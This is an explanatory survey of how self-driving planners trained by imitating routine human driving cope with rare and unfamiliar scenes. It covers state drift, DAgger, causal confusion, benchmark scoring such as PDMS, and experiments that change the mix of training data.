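# How driving planners trained mostly on routine driving handle unfamiliar situations

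## What these planners learn from, and what is missing

The planner in a self-driving car is the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, several times a second. It works from what other software detects around the car. Its output is a trajectory, a list of future positions with a time for each, which further software turns into steering and braking. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, as rules and formulas for scoring possible trajectories. Many newer planners are neural networks that learn by copying recorded driving, nearly all of which is uneventful because the drivers were skilled.

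A network trained only to copy calm, competent driving has had few examples of what to do when something unusual happens, such as a sofa falling off a lorry. If a company installs that network in a thousand cars, all of them may mishandle the sofa in the same way. Whether planners actually behave like this depends on the details of how they are trained and tested.

### One red light

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h on a city street, and the car ahead is slowing for a red light. A competent driver brakes and stops 22 metres further on, three metres behind the other car.

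*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner from the robotaxi company Waymo. The planner receives top-down drawings that show the lanes and crossings, the recent states of the traffic lights, the speed limit, the intended route, boxes for the other road users, and dots for the car's own past positions. It returns future positions with a heading and a speed at each, and a separate controller works out the steering and braking. Many later planners are "end-to-end", meaning that one network turns raw sensor data into a trajectory. In the benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, the planner receives eight camera views, laser scans, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right, and it must return a four-second trajectory.

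Training a planner to reproduce what expert drivers did in recorded scenes goes by the name of imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats every moment of the recording as a separate exercise. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the objective as

minimise over θ:  (1/N) Σ L( yᵢ , π(oᵢ; θ) )

Here oᵢ is what the sensors recorded at moment i, yᵢ is what the expert then did, π is the network, θ is the set of its adjustable parameters, and N is the number of examples. L measures the gap between the network's plan and the expert's driving, for instance the average distance between them in metres. If the expert stopped after 22 metres and the plan stops after 26, training adjusts θ to bring the plan slightly closer to 22. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million such examples, about 60 days of continuous driving.

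The imitation objective has no term for collisions. If one plan stops after 26 metres, one metre into the vehicle ahead, and another stops after 18, leaving a generous gap, a loss based on distance from the human driver's trajectory can penalise both equally. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar braking scene to argue that imitation cannot distinguish safe plans from unsafe ones when both look human.

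A network can also learn to copy the expert's behaviour without learning what caused it. In most recorded moments of a stop, the expert is already braking, so the network can usually predict braking from the car's recent motion without using the traffic light. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a network may stop for a stop sign only when its past positions show it already slowing down, and so never stop when it drives by itself. They removed the past positions from half of the training examples to force the network to use other cues.

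Pure behaviour cloning is now mostly a starting point. Yang and colleagues survey what developers add afterwards: corrections from a stronger "teacher" planner, pairs of better and worse trajectories, and rewards. Several of these additions bring failures back into training, which makes them important to the discussion below.

### How routine the recordings are

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Waymo researchers Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) looked through a random sample of segments from their fleet's driving logs. They estimated by eye that the self-driving car was the only road user moving in about half of them. In another quarter, others were moving but were perhaps too far away to matter. That leaves only about a quarter of the data in which somebody else was clearly close enough to react to. This led the team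 to test whether training on harder segments works better.

Other datasets look similar. According to *NAVSIM*, about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a public dataset, are trivial straight driving. On the much larger collection that the benchmark draws on, a planner that only holds its speed and heading scores 79 out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, while human drivers score 91. The benchmark therefore excludes scenes that this simple planner could handle, which lowers the planner's score to 22. It also excludes scenes in which the human's own trajectory scored below 80, which removes faulty annotations but also any scene in which the human drove badly.

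Balancing the data by hand has a limited effect. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, recorded a simulated expert in the CARLA driving simulator and set quotas for left turns, right turns and going straight. Most of a 30-second recording of a turn is still the approach and the exit, so 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, only 2% showed any braking, and even red lights appeared in only a minority.

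Very unusual scenes are far rarer. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo logs for "long-tail" situations such as construction zones, cars cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. Automatic criteria picked out 6,888 miles (0.1%), and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

Part of this calm is deliberate. The nuPlan dataset contains 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) used human drivers, told to drive naturally and safely, so that planners would not learn bad habits from automated driving. They also left out driving at night and in heavy rain, which would have degraded the automatic labels.

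### What "seeing failures" can mean

A recording can be rare without containing a failure, as when a driver steers safely around a sofa in the road. People who say that planners "never see failures" may mean any of four different things are missing from the data, and ordinary driving logs lack some of these more than others.

Logs do contain some dangerous scenes in which the recorded driver avoids harm. For example, the car ahead brakes hard for a child at the crossing, and the driver stops in time. Behaviour cloning can use such scenes directly because the planner can copy the driver's response, but logs contain too few of them.

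Recovery examples are even scarcer. They show a car correcting a bad situation, such as approaching a red light too fast or being half a metre too close to the kerb. Competent drivers seldom get into such situations, and Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFER* that demonstrations without mistakes also lack corrections. Bansal and colleagues created artificial recoveries by taking a recorded trajectory, moving its midpoint by up to half a metre, turning the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitting a smooth curve back to the original path. They gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve.

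A negative example is a trajectory labelled as one to avoid, such as a plan that hits the car ahead. Ordinary driving logs lack these labels, and plain behaviour cloning could not use them anyway, because it trains the network to copy every trajectory it is given, even a recorded crash. Learning from negative examples requires a different training objective. Shang and colleagues train their planner on pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. The rejected trajectory is close to the human's path but does badly in a simulator's safety checks.

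In reinforcement learning, the planner learns from its own failures, which a driving log cannot contain. When it hits the car ahead in simulation, it receives a low reward, and the training procedure makes that behaviour less likely. Qu and colleagues point out that the planner learns the outcome of each failure, a collision or a low reward, but not what it should have done instead.

Real systems don't separate these categories cleanly. Bansal and colleagues had no real collisions in their data and doubted that a network would learn to avoid them from good driving alone. So they let some of the altered trajectories run into other cars or off the road, and added a loss for any overlap between the car's planned position and another road user, which gave the planner a penalty without any trial driving. Still, an experiment that adds recoveries is weak evidence about negative examples, and vice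 versa.

### Testing a planner, and two ways to leave the training data

Open-loop testing compares a plan with what the expert did, without carrying the plan out. If the planner brakes slightly late at a red light, it loses a little accuracy, and the next test moment starts again from the expert's position. Closed-loop testing lets the planner drive, usually in a simulator. Late braking then leaves the car close to the light at a speed the expert never had there, and the next plan has to start from that situation.

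The two tests can rank the same planners in opposite order. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran both tests in the nuPlan simulator, with scores from 0 to 100. Their small network scored 86 open-loop and at most 54 closed-loop. A rule-based planner over twenty years old, which follows the lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, scored 38 open-loop and up to 77 closed-loop. In one scenario, the network's small errors fed into its later plans until the car left the road.

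That is state drift: the car's own errors take it to positions the expert never occupied. The other way to leave the training data is scene shift, a change in the surroundings, such as a junction with an unfamiliar layout or a crowd of cyclists at the light. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, built separate tests for the two, which is sensible because the remedies differ. Recovery examples address drift. They do nothing obvious for a planner that has never met a tram. (How fast errors can pile up under drift has a formal treatment, which belongs to the theory.)

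### The scores

The nuPlan closed-loop score multiplies a set of checks by a weighted average. In the version Karnchanachari and colleagues give, the checks cover collisions that are the planner's fault, leaving the drivable area, failing to make progress, and driving against traffic. The average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2). A serious violation sets the scenario's score to zero.

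NAVSIM uses a relative of this score, the PDMS, named after a rule-based planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

| Symbol | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC | no at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a road user, 0.5 after hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | drivable-area compliance | 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1 |
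| EP | ego progress | distance along the route as a share of what a safe reference planner could cover, from 0 to 1 |
| TTC | time to collision | 0 if holding speed and heading would at any point bring a collision too soon, otherwise 1 |
| C | comfort | 1 if acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within limits |

A planner that approaches the red light smoothly and covers 80% of the reference distance scores 1 × 1 × (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92. If it follows another car too closely, TTC falls to 0 and the score drops to (4 + 0 + 2)/12 = 0.5. If it hits the other car, NC is 0, so the whole score is 0. Researchers usually multiply the scores by 100 and average them over scenes.

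The formula has no term for traffic lights, so a planner at the front of the queue could run a red light at an empty crossing without losing points. The extended version, EPDMS, adds checks for driving direction and traffic lights that multiply the score, and weighted terms for lane keeping and a fuller measure of comfort (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*). It also waives a penalty where the human driver broke the same rule. Some versions add a second stage, described in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), which also tests the planner on synthetic follow-up scenes and gives the most weight to those nearest to where its first plan ended.

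PDMS falls between the two kinds of testing. The planner produces one four-second plan, a simulated controller follows it, and the other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, so *S2Planner* (2026) warns against reading the result as long-run closed-loop driving. PDMS still correlates with closed-loop results better than plain distance from the expert does. Wang and colleagues compared published scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 for PDMS across only eight planners, against −0.36 (not statistically significant) for distance across seven. The correlation for the collision term alone was only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

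These averages are a poor measure of how a planner handles rare situations. A planner can raise its mean by making better progress in a thousand easy scenes and still occasionally hit a stopped car. Xu and colleagues add that the terms in the score can be misleading in emergencies, when leaving the road may be the right choice, or when the obstacle is a flock of birds that no one can draw a bounding box around.

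### When many cars fail together

A common-mode failure in driving occurs when several vehicles or planners fail in the same situation from a shared cause. In the simplest case, the planners are identical copies, which produce much the same trajectory when given the same inputs. If one copy stays at a red light while a police officer waves the queue through, the others will stay there too. No experiment is needed to establish this, but evidence is needed on how often one trigger reaches many cars at once and how much harm follows.

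Two companies may use different networks and still train their planners on similar recordings of uneventful driving. How much the planners' failures overlap matters most when one is supposed to back up the other. If each fails in one scene in a thousand, and independently, both fail together in one scene in a million. If they fail in the same scenes, the backup prevents no failures and the rate stays at one in a thousand. Similar training data is a reason to expect a rate closer to one in a thousand, but it doesn't determine the rate for a particular pair.

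Three questions remain. The first is whether planners handle rare situations worse because their training lacks failures. A planner may mishandle the sofa because sofas are rare, because it never learned from a crash, or because the scene is hard for anyone, and we can't tell which from a poor score. The second is whether different planners fail in the same scenes more often than the difficulty of those scenes would explain. The third is whether negative examples help more than the same effort spent on safe answers and recoveries.

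## What theory predicts about missing failure cases

The oldest theory of imitation learning bounds how bad state drift can get, but it doesn't cover unfamiliar obstacles, such as a sofa in the road. Separate arguments about misleading cues, the training loss and the rarity of such events are more relevant to those cases.

### How small errors accumulate

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a behaviour-cloned planner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the length of the drive. We can see why by dividing a drive into T steps, with one decision at each. Each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if the planner does something the expert would not have done. We write e for the planner's error rate in situations the expert encounters.

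Until its first mistake, the planner has chosen exactly as the expert would, so it is still in familiar situations and the rate e applies. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most eT. After that mistake the car may be somewhere that no recording covers, and nothing in the training limits what the planner does there. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, and there are at most T of them:

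extra cost ≤ (chance of a mistake) × (cost of the worst aftermath) ≤ eT × T = eT²

With e = 0.0001 and T = 100, the chance of a mistake during a drive is about 1%, a mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, and the bound is therefore an average of 1 bad step per drive. In the worst case, about 99 of every 100 drives go perfectly and one goes wrong almost throughout. Mistakes come halfway through on average, so about 0.5 is more realistic, but the growth with T is still quadratic. Ross and Bagnell showed that the bound is tight by constructing a problem in which cloning does this badly.

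The extra cost can be lower if the planner's error rate is just as low in the states it reaches by itself. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) define u as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Their proof starts with the expert driving the whole way, then gives the planner control of one more step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times e, the chance of a wrong action, so T handovers add at most ueT. If the expert can undo any mistake at once, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example falls from 1 to 0.01.

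In driving, the size of u depends on the mistake. If the car is half a metre off-centre, a good driver corrects it within a second or two, so u is small. If the planner has just pulled out in front of a lorry, nobody can recover, so u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The cost scale is another limitation, because a step spent in a collision counts no more than a step spent slightly out of position.

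### DAgger, or correcting the planner where it goes

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to get a low error rate in the states the planner itself reaches. The expert drives first, and the planner trains on the recording. Then the planner drives while the expert records the right action for each state the planner reaches. The planner trains again on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

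In a 3D racing game where the kart could fall off the track, a simple controller trained on a human's laps kept falling off. More laps did not help, because they were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling after 15 rounds of about one lap each. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports three or four failures a lap without DAgger and almost none with it, for the same number of expert examples. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a controller trained to copy it never saw what to do right up against one and often got stuck there.

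DAgger adds examples of recovery to the training data, and it doesn't label the planner's own actions as ones to avoid. Its success is therefore good evidence that a lack of recovery examples does harm, but not evidence about negative examples.

The guarantee requires that some planner of the chosen type can achieve a low error on all the states that arise during training, and that the learning method keeps its average loss close to that of the best such planner. Bagnell notes that proofs of the second condition exist only for learners simpler than the neural networks in most current planners, although DAgger often works with neural networks anyway. DAgger is also awkward with human experts, who have to steer a car that does not respond to them. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes a variant, *HG-DAgger*, that lets the expert take over when the situation becomes unsafe and hand back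 control afterwards.

### When cloning escapes the quadratic growth

The eT² bound is a worst case. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three situations to show when it applies. In the easy one, the planner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and enough data removes the error. In the hard one, the planner cannot do so and the expert never visits some of the states the planner will reach, which makes quadratic growth in error unavoidable without further help from the expert.

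In the intermediate case, the planner is imperfect but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally. If the planner reaches no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning is at most CueT. The table evaluates the three bounds at e = 0.0001, u = 1 and C = 10. Kieto's planner makes 20 decisions a second, so a minute of driving is 1,200 steps.

| Situation | Bound on extra cost | T = 100 | T = 1,200 |
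|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, worst case | eT² | 1 | 144 |
| Cloning, expert visits every state the planner reaches | CueT | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Low error in the planner's own states | ueT | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Bagnell advises reading T as how long one mistake can keep causing others, rather than as the length of the trip. If a car usually settles back into its lane within two seconds, the relevant T for Kieto's planner is closer to 40 than to 1,200.

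*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) challenges the old result more strongly. The older analysis estimates the error at a single step and scales it up to a whole drive, while this paper directly analyses the chance that the planner would disagree with the expert anywhere on the drive. It trains the planner with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving low probability to what the expert did. If the same network makes the decision at every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the chance of any disagreement falls in inverse proportion to the number of recorded drives, however long each one is. The gap in performance between the planner and the expert then grows at most in proportion to T, the number of steps in a drive. Without further assumptions, even having an expert correct the planner cannot improve on that limit.

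The main condition is that the planner can represent the expert exactly. This condition can fail if drivers react to things the car's sensors miss, such as a nod from a pedestrian. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compared cloning with DAgger on simulated tasks where the condition failed, and cloning got markedly worse over longer runs. Foster and colleagues had seen little such effect when the condition held, so the paper suggests that errors build up more because of the mismatch between planner and expert than because of a shortage of data.

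Steering and braking are also continuous quantities, and a planner never matches a steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. For illustration, a one-millimetre deviation that grows 10% a step passes 13 metres after 100 steps. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data but need opposite corrections, so a planner that copies the expert closely must destabilise one of them. The result applies to planners whose output varies smoothly with the input and has no complicated randomness. Cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data is spread widely enough around the usual path, and committing to several actions at a time also helped in the paper's simulations.

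Experts also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that the expert occasionally acts at random and ask how many drives a learner needs to match the expert without those random actions. The number can grow exponentially with the length of the drives if the learner has only recordings, but it grows only polynomially if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner itself reaches.

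These results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Together they allow anything from almost no accumulation of error to exponential growth. No proof shows where a particular driving planner falls in that range, so engineers have to measure this in closed-loop tests. Foster and colleagues' guarantee also concerns the average over drives like the recorded ones. A planner can satisfy it and still fail every time in a scene that occurs on one drive in a million, because such rare failures barely change the average.

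### Learning the wrong cue

Copying the expert's braking without learning its cause is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned network can learn to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recordings but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to learn from the pedestrian in front instead. Driving that gets worse with more information is the telltale sign of causal confusion.

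The car's own recent motion can mislead a planner in the same way as the dashboard light. In an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that de Haan and colleagues cite, a network that also received the car's past positions did better on held-out demonstrations than one that did not. But when driving, it averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, and covered about half the distance. The collision figures vary a lot between runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

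*DriveMLP* (2026) reports a similar effect in the nuPlan simulator. Adding the car's own state to the inputs of a transformer trained by behavior cloning lowered its closed-loop score from 61 to 55, and a simpler network trained the same way lost about one point. When the simpler network was trained by reinforcement learning instead, adding the state raised its score from 79 to 90. The car's state is evidently useful, and the lower scores seem to come from learning to use it by imitation.

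Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal label. When the network can see everything the expert reacted to, they argue, unlimited and varied data would eventually separate the cue from the cause, so this is another case of state drift. In their example a car brakes once by mistake at a yellow light, takes its own braking as a reason to brake, and stays stuck in the loop. The dispute affects which remedy to expect. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-control case in which copying an input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no quantity of data removes the shortcut. It adds that existing fixes have not been shown to carry over from one instance to another. (Hiding the past positions in half of the examples, as Bansal and colleagues did, is one such fix.)

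Newer and much larger models have the problem too. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. In simulation, 58% of the sampled plans hit a stationary obstacle placed in the car's lane. The model's internal image representation encoded the obstacle's presence, which a simple classifier could read from it almost perfectly. But on clips of unusual events, removing the car's speed history changed the planned forward motion about twelve times as much as blanking the cameras. At close range most plans did brake, but too late. When the researchers steered the plan generator away from the obstacle's exact position, without retraining the model, the share of plans that hit it fell to 14.5%.

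Misleading cues and missing failure cases are most directly linked through the car's speed history. In competent driving, a car close to a stopped obstacle is nearly always slowing already, so its speed history and the obstacle both indicate braking. The two cues indicate different actions when the car is near the obstacle and still moving fast, and Cercola and colleagues note that human drivers rarely let that happen. They did not vary the training data, so this explanation for the model's behaviour remains untested. If it is right, the missing examples are of hard braking that starts late, which can be recorded without a crash.

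### A loss that ignores danger

As with braking too late or too early, a squared-distance loss penalises sideways errors equally in both directions. If the human drives one metre from a wall, the loss is 0.5² = 0.25 whether a plan passes half a metre closer or half a metre further out. At a full metre, the loss is 1 for both plans, although one scrapes the wall and the other leaves more room. Shang and colleagues add that in a tight overtaking manoeuvre, a plan can stay very close to the human's path, and so have almost no loss, but still hit something.

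Averaging makes matters worse. If half of the recorded drivers pass a sofa 1.5 metres to the left and the other half pass it 1.5 metres to the right, a plan that goes left has an expected squared loss of (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. A plan that drives straight into the sofa, which no recorded driver did, is 1.5 metres from every recorded path, so its loss is only 2.25, the lowest possible. Planners that choose among a fixed set of candidate trajectories, as Shang and colleagues' does, can avoid this averaging, but not the symmetry.

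A planner that copied the expert perfectly would have zero loss and drive as safely as the expert. When the copy is imperfect, the loss penalises harmful and harmless errors of the same size equally, so it doesn't push errors towards the harmless side. Training on more safe driving makes the errors smaller but doesn't change this.

### The arithmetic of rarity

If an event happens once per 100,000 miles on average, each mile has a 99.999% chance of not containing it, so a log of 100,000 miles has about a 37% chance (0.99999^100,000) of containing none. For an event that happens once per million miles, the same log has about a 90% chance of containing none. A log needs roughly 300,000 miles to have a 95% chance of recording the more common event at least once, and three million for the rarer one.

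This assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate. Real events cluster by season and place, which makes a log more likely to miss some kinds entirely. For example, a log from one warm city may contain no black ice, however long it gets.

Events that are individually rare can be common in total. If there are a thousand kinds of rare event, each occurring once per million miles, a 100,000-mile log will contain about 95 of the kinds and miss about 905. A fleet of a thousand cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will encounter about a hundred of these events every day, and around 90 of them will be of a kind missing from the log.

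Large companies have far longer logs. In the 6.39 million miles that Xu and colleagues searched, a once-per-million-miles event should appear about six times, and the chance that it never appears is only 0.2%. But six examples have almost no effect on the average training loss. If one training example in a million shows the event and the planner gets it wrong by five metres, the squared error of 25 adds 0.000025 to the average loss, as much as an error of five millimetres in every example. Removing that tiny error would lower the loss as much as learning to handle the event.

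### From "no failures seen" to "fails when it matters"

A planner that has never seen a failure will not necessarily fail in a critical situation, because planners can sometimes avoid outcomes they have never seen. Stopping for a sofa in the road, for example, requires braking, which is common in ordinary driving. Stopping then depends on whether the network treats the sofa like the things it has learned to brake for.

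A planner could learn to slow down for anything solid in its path, or only for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. On a driving log without debris, the two rules give identical plans and identical losses, so training on that log can't favour either rule. Which one the network learns then depends on its design, how it represents objects, and any earlier training. A planner that learned the first rule would stop for a sofa in the road, even if it had trained only on safe driving, while one that learned the second would hit it. Another million miles of the same driving would not reveal which rule a planner had learned.

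Kieto's experiment is a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim. The planner trained on 3.3 hours of simulated autopilot driving, with no deliberately added recovery examples, then drove for hours on familiar and unfamiliar routes without a collision. Kieto also saw it return from large deviations. But these were informal observations, and the car was alone on the road. The recordings also began up to a quarter of a metre and three degrees off the ideal position, so they included some small corrections. The result shows that drift doesn't always ruin a cloned planner, but the experiment didn't test how the planner handles traffic or obstacles such as sofas.

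Negative examples show where safe driving ends. Suppose all the recorded drivers pass a wall with about a metre to spare. Another recording at 1.1 metres adds a little information about what drivers prefer, but none of these recordings shows whether passing at 0.3 metres is merely unusual or already a collision. The planner can learn which side of the human's path is dangerous, and roughly where the danger begins, from a trajectory that touches the wall and is labelled as one to avoid.

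A negative example gives a planner less information about what to do than a positive one. A planner that learns only not to drive straight into a sofa on the road could still swerve into oncoming traffic, whereas one recording of a driver braking safely shows an action it can use. Qu and colleagues try to provide both kinds of example by letting weak planners fail in simulation while an expert labels each state along the way with the right action.

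In theory, the lack of failures should also matter more for planners that predict the outcomes of many candidate actions and choose the best one than for planners that only clone driving. If the predictor has learned only from competent driving, its estimates for reckless actions are unreliable, and some will be far too optimistic. Because the planner searches for the highest estimate, it tends to select the actions that the predictor overrates. A cloned planner doesn't favour unfamiliar actions in this way, because it doesn't search for better ones.

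## Experiments that change the mix of training data

To test whether a planner crashes in rare scenes because of its training data, researchers can change the recordings, keep the planner and training method fixed, and see whether the driving changes. Several groups have done roughly this since 2019. Most varied how often the recordings showed a good driver handling a difficult scene. None added recordings of crashes, so the results are only indirect evidence about the effect of leaving failures out of the training data.

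### Ten hours against a hundred

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) showed that a planner trained to imitate an expert driver can get worse with more data. They recorded an automated expert in one small town in the CARLA simulator, then trained the same network on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of the recordings. The expert knew the exact position of every other road user and drove without crashing. The town has 2.9 km of road, so 100 hours of driving probably covered the same streets hundreds of times.

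The planners were tested on a new benchmark, NoCrash, which ends an attempt at the first significant collision or when time runs out. The older CARLA benchmark counted an attempt as a success if the car reached its destination, even if it had hit something on the way. In NoCrash, each planner drives 25 routes in each of three settings: an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic. Some of the tests use a town and weather absent from the training data.

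The planners trained on 10 hours of data did best in most conditions. The table shows how results in the unfamiliar town and weather changed when the training data grew from 10 to 100 hours.

| Traffic | Reached the destination | Hit a vehicle or pedestrian | Timed out or hit something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 91% → 55% | 0% → 0% | 9% → 45% |
| Regular | 57% → 43% | 29% → 21% | 14% → 37% |
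| Dense | 25% → 13% | 51% → 43% | 24% → 45% |

The planner with more data hit fewer vehicles and pedestrians, but it often stopped and didn't start again. In the empty town, the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. (A car that stands still also hits very little, so the lower collision rates may not mean better driving.)

Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car that is stationary, for example at a red light, is almost always still stationary a moment later, so the network can learn not to accelerate when the car's speed is zero. This is the same kind of causal confusion as with the brake light on the dashboard. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the camera image reduced the problem and, with 10 hours of data, raised success in the empty unfamiliar town from 66% to 90%.

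Their broader explanation is dataset bias. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours of data add far more examples of these than of unusual reactions. The planner also reacted better to car models and colours that were common in the training data.

The decline in the table did not occur in every condition. In the training town and weather, ten times as much data changed the success rate by four points at most. With new weather in the same town, success fell only in dense traffic, from 47% to 38%. The networks had started from weights learned on ordinary photographs. Among planners without this pretraining, those trained on 100 hours did best, but they still did worse than the pretrained 10-hour ones. Chance also had a large effect, since retraining the same pretrained network with a different random seed could change its success rate in dense traffic by up to 38%. So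 more hours of repetitive driving can fail to help, but we can't tell from these results whether recordings of crashes would have helped.

### Easy scenes and hard scenes

Bronstein and colleagues ran a larger test on Waymo's own data, which covered more than 14,000 hours of driving in over five million ten-second segments. To identify the hard segments, they used results from Waymo's routine simulations of planners under development on recorded scenes. They took 5,600 segments in which a simulated planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it did not, and trained a "difficulty model" to predict the outcome from the recording alone. They then used this model to score all the training segments and sorted them into tenths, from easiest to hardest.

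The same planner was trained on different selections of these segments, always for the same number of steps, and then drove 20,000 randomly chosen test segments in simulation. The ± figures are standard errors over ten training runs. Progress is the distance the planner covered as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

| Training data | Collision (%) | Off road (%) | Left the route (%) | Any failure (%) | Progress (%) |
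|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.46 ± 0.09 | 0.73 | 1.38 | 3.33 | 81.2 |
| Random 10% | 1.50 ± 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 3.28 | 81.1 |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15 ± 0.11 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 5.91 | 81.9 |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23 ± 0.09 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 3.10 | 78.0 |
| 10%, over half of it from the hardest tenth | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 3.07 | 80.7 |
| 10%, an even mix at first, then gradually harder | 1.25 ± 0.04 | 0.74 | 1.19 | 2.92 | 80.5 |
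| Hardest 10% plus easiest 10% | 1.28 ± 0.07 | 0.65 | 1.18 | 2.94 | 80.0 |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39 ± 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.53 | 3.66 | 79.4 |

The planner trained on the easiest tenth of the segments crashed 2.8 times as often as the one trained on a random tenth. Both had the same network, amount of data and number of training steps, so the difference must come from the choice of segments. Every planner in the study crashed more often on harder test segments, so the planner trained on the easiest segments presumably had a collision rate on the hardest test segments well above its 4.15% average.

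The easiest segments were mostly simple, such as one-lane roads with nobody else around. A planner trained only on those had little chance to learn about other road users, though it was the best at following its route. Ordinary driving logs are much less one-sided, so the comparison shows that the mix can matter a great deal, but not that training on ordinary logs harms a planner this much.

The paper's headline result is 15% fewer collisions with 10% of the data. This compares the gradually harder mix, with a collision rate of 1.25%, to the full dataset, with 1.46%. The gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A random tenth of the data did about as well as the full dataset, so using only 10% is less of an achievement than it sounds. The other nine tenths apparently added nothing, though they might have with a larger network or longer training,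 neither of which the team tried.

The gains were larger on hard test segments. The planner trained on the hardest 10% of the data and the one trained on the mix weighted most heavily towards hard segments both crashed much less often than the one trained on a random 10%, on the hardest tenth of test segments and on the hardest hundredth. On easy segments, they did no better than the planner trained on a random 10% and sometimes did worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route. Adding the easiest 10% back into the training data largely fixed that. Training on only the hardest 1% led to more failures overall than training on a random 10%. The planner trained on the hardest 10% also covered less distance than most, so some of its advantage may come from driving more slowly.

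A variation in the paper's appendix helps to explain why hard segments work. Here the team drew more examples from whichever tenths currently had the highest training loss, until at least three quarters came from the hardest tenth. Collisions fell to 1.06%, the lowest rate in the study. The team then kept the same kind of sampling but scaled down the loss on the oversampled segments, so that each tenth had its original influence again. Collisions rose to 1.99%, and with half the correction the rate was 1.47%. It apparently isn't enough for the planner to meet hard segments often. They also have to count for more in the loss, as the arithmetic of rare events would suggest. (The correction makes training noisier, which is probably why the result was worse than for a random tenth.)

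### The same recordings with different weights

In *FlowDrive*, Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025) changed only how often each recording was sampled during training. They used a million scenes from nuPlan. A sample of that size may contain 350,000 scenes in which the car is stationary and about one in which it changes lanes with another vehicle ahead.

Researchers tried two ways of rebalancing the nuPlan training scenes. One used nuPlan's own labels, such as merging or stopping at a traffic light, and drew scenes with rarer labels more often. The other sorted the scenes into 20 groups by the shape of the path the human drove next, and drew scenes with rarer path shapes more often. In simulation with traffic that reacts to the car, the planner scored 81.9 out of 100 with no rebalancing, 80.1 with rebalancing by label and 85.4 with rebalancing by path.

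Rebalancing by label made results worse because the labels are a poor guide to what the car does. The car may still be driving straight ahead in a scene with a rare label. The team counted the paths and found that rebalancing had only slightly reduced the share of stationary scenes and had increased some other movements that were already common. Someone who collects "rare scenarios" by name could easily make the same mistake.

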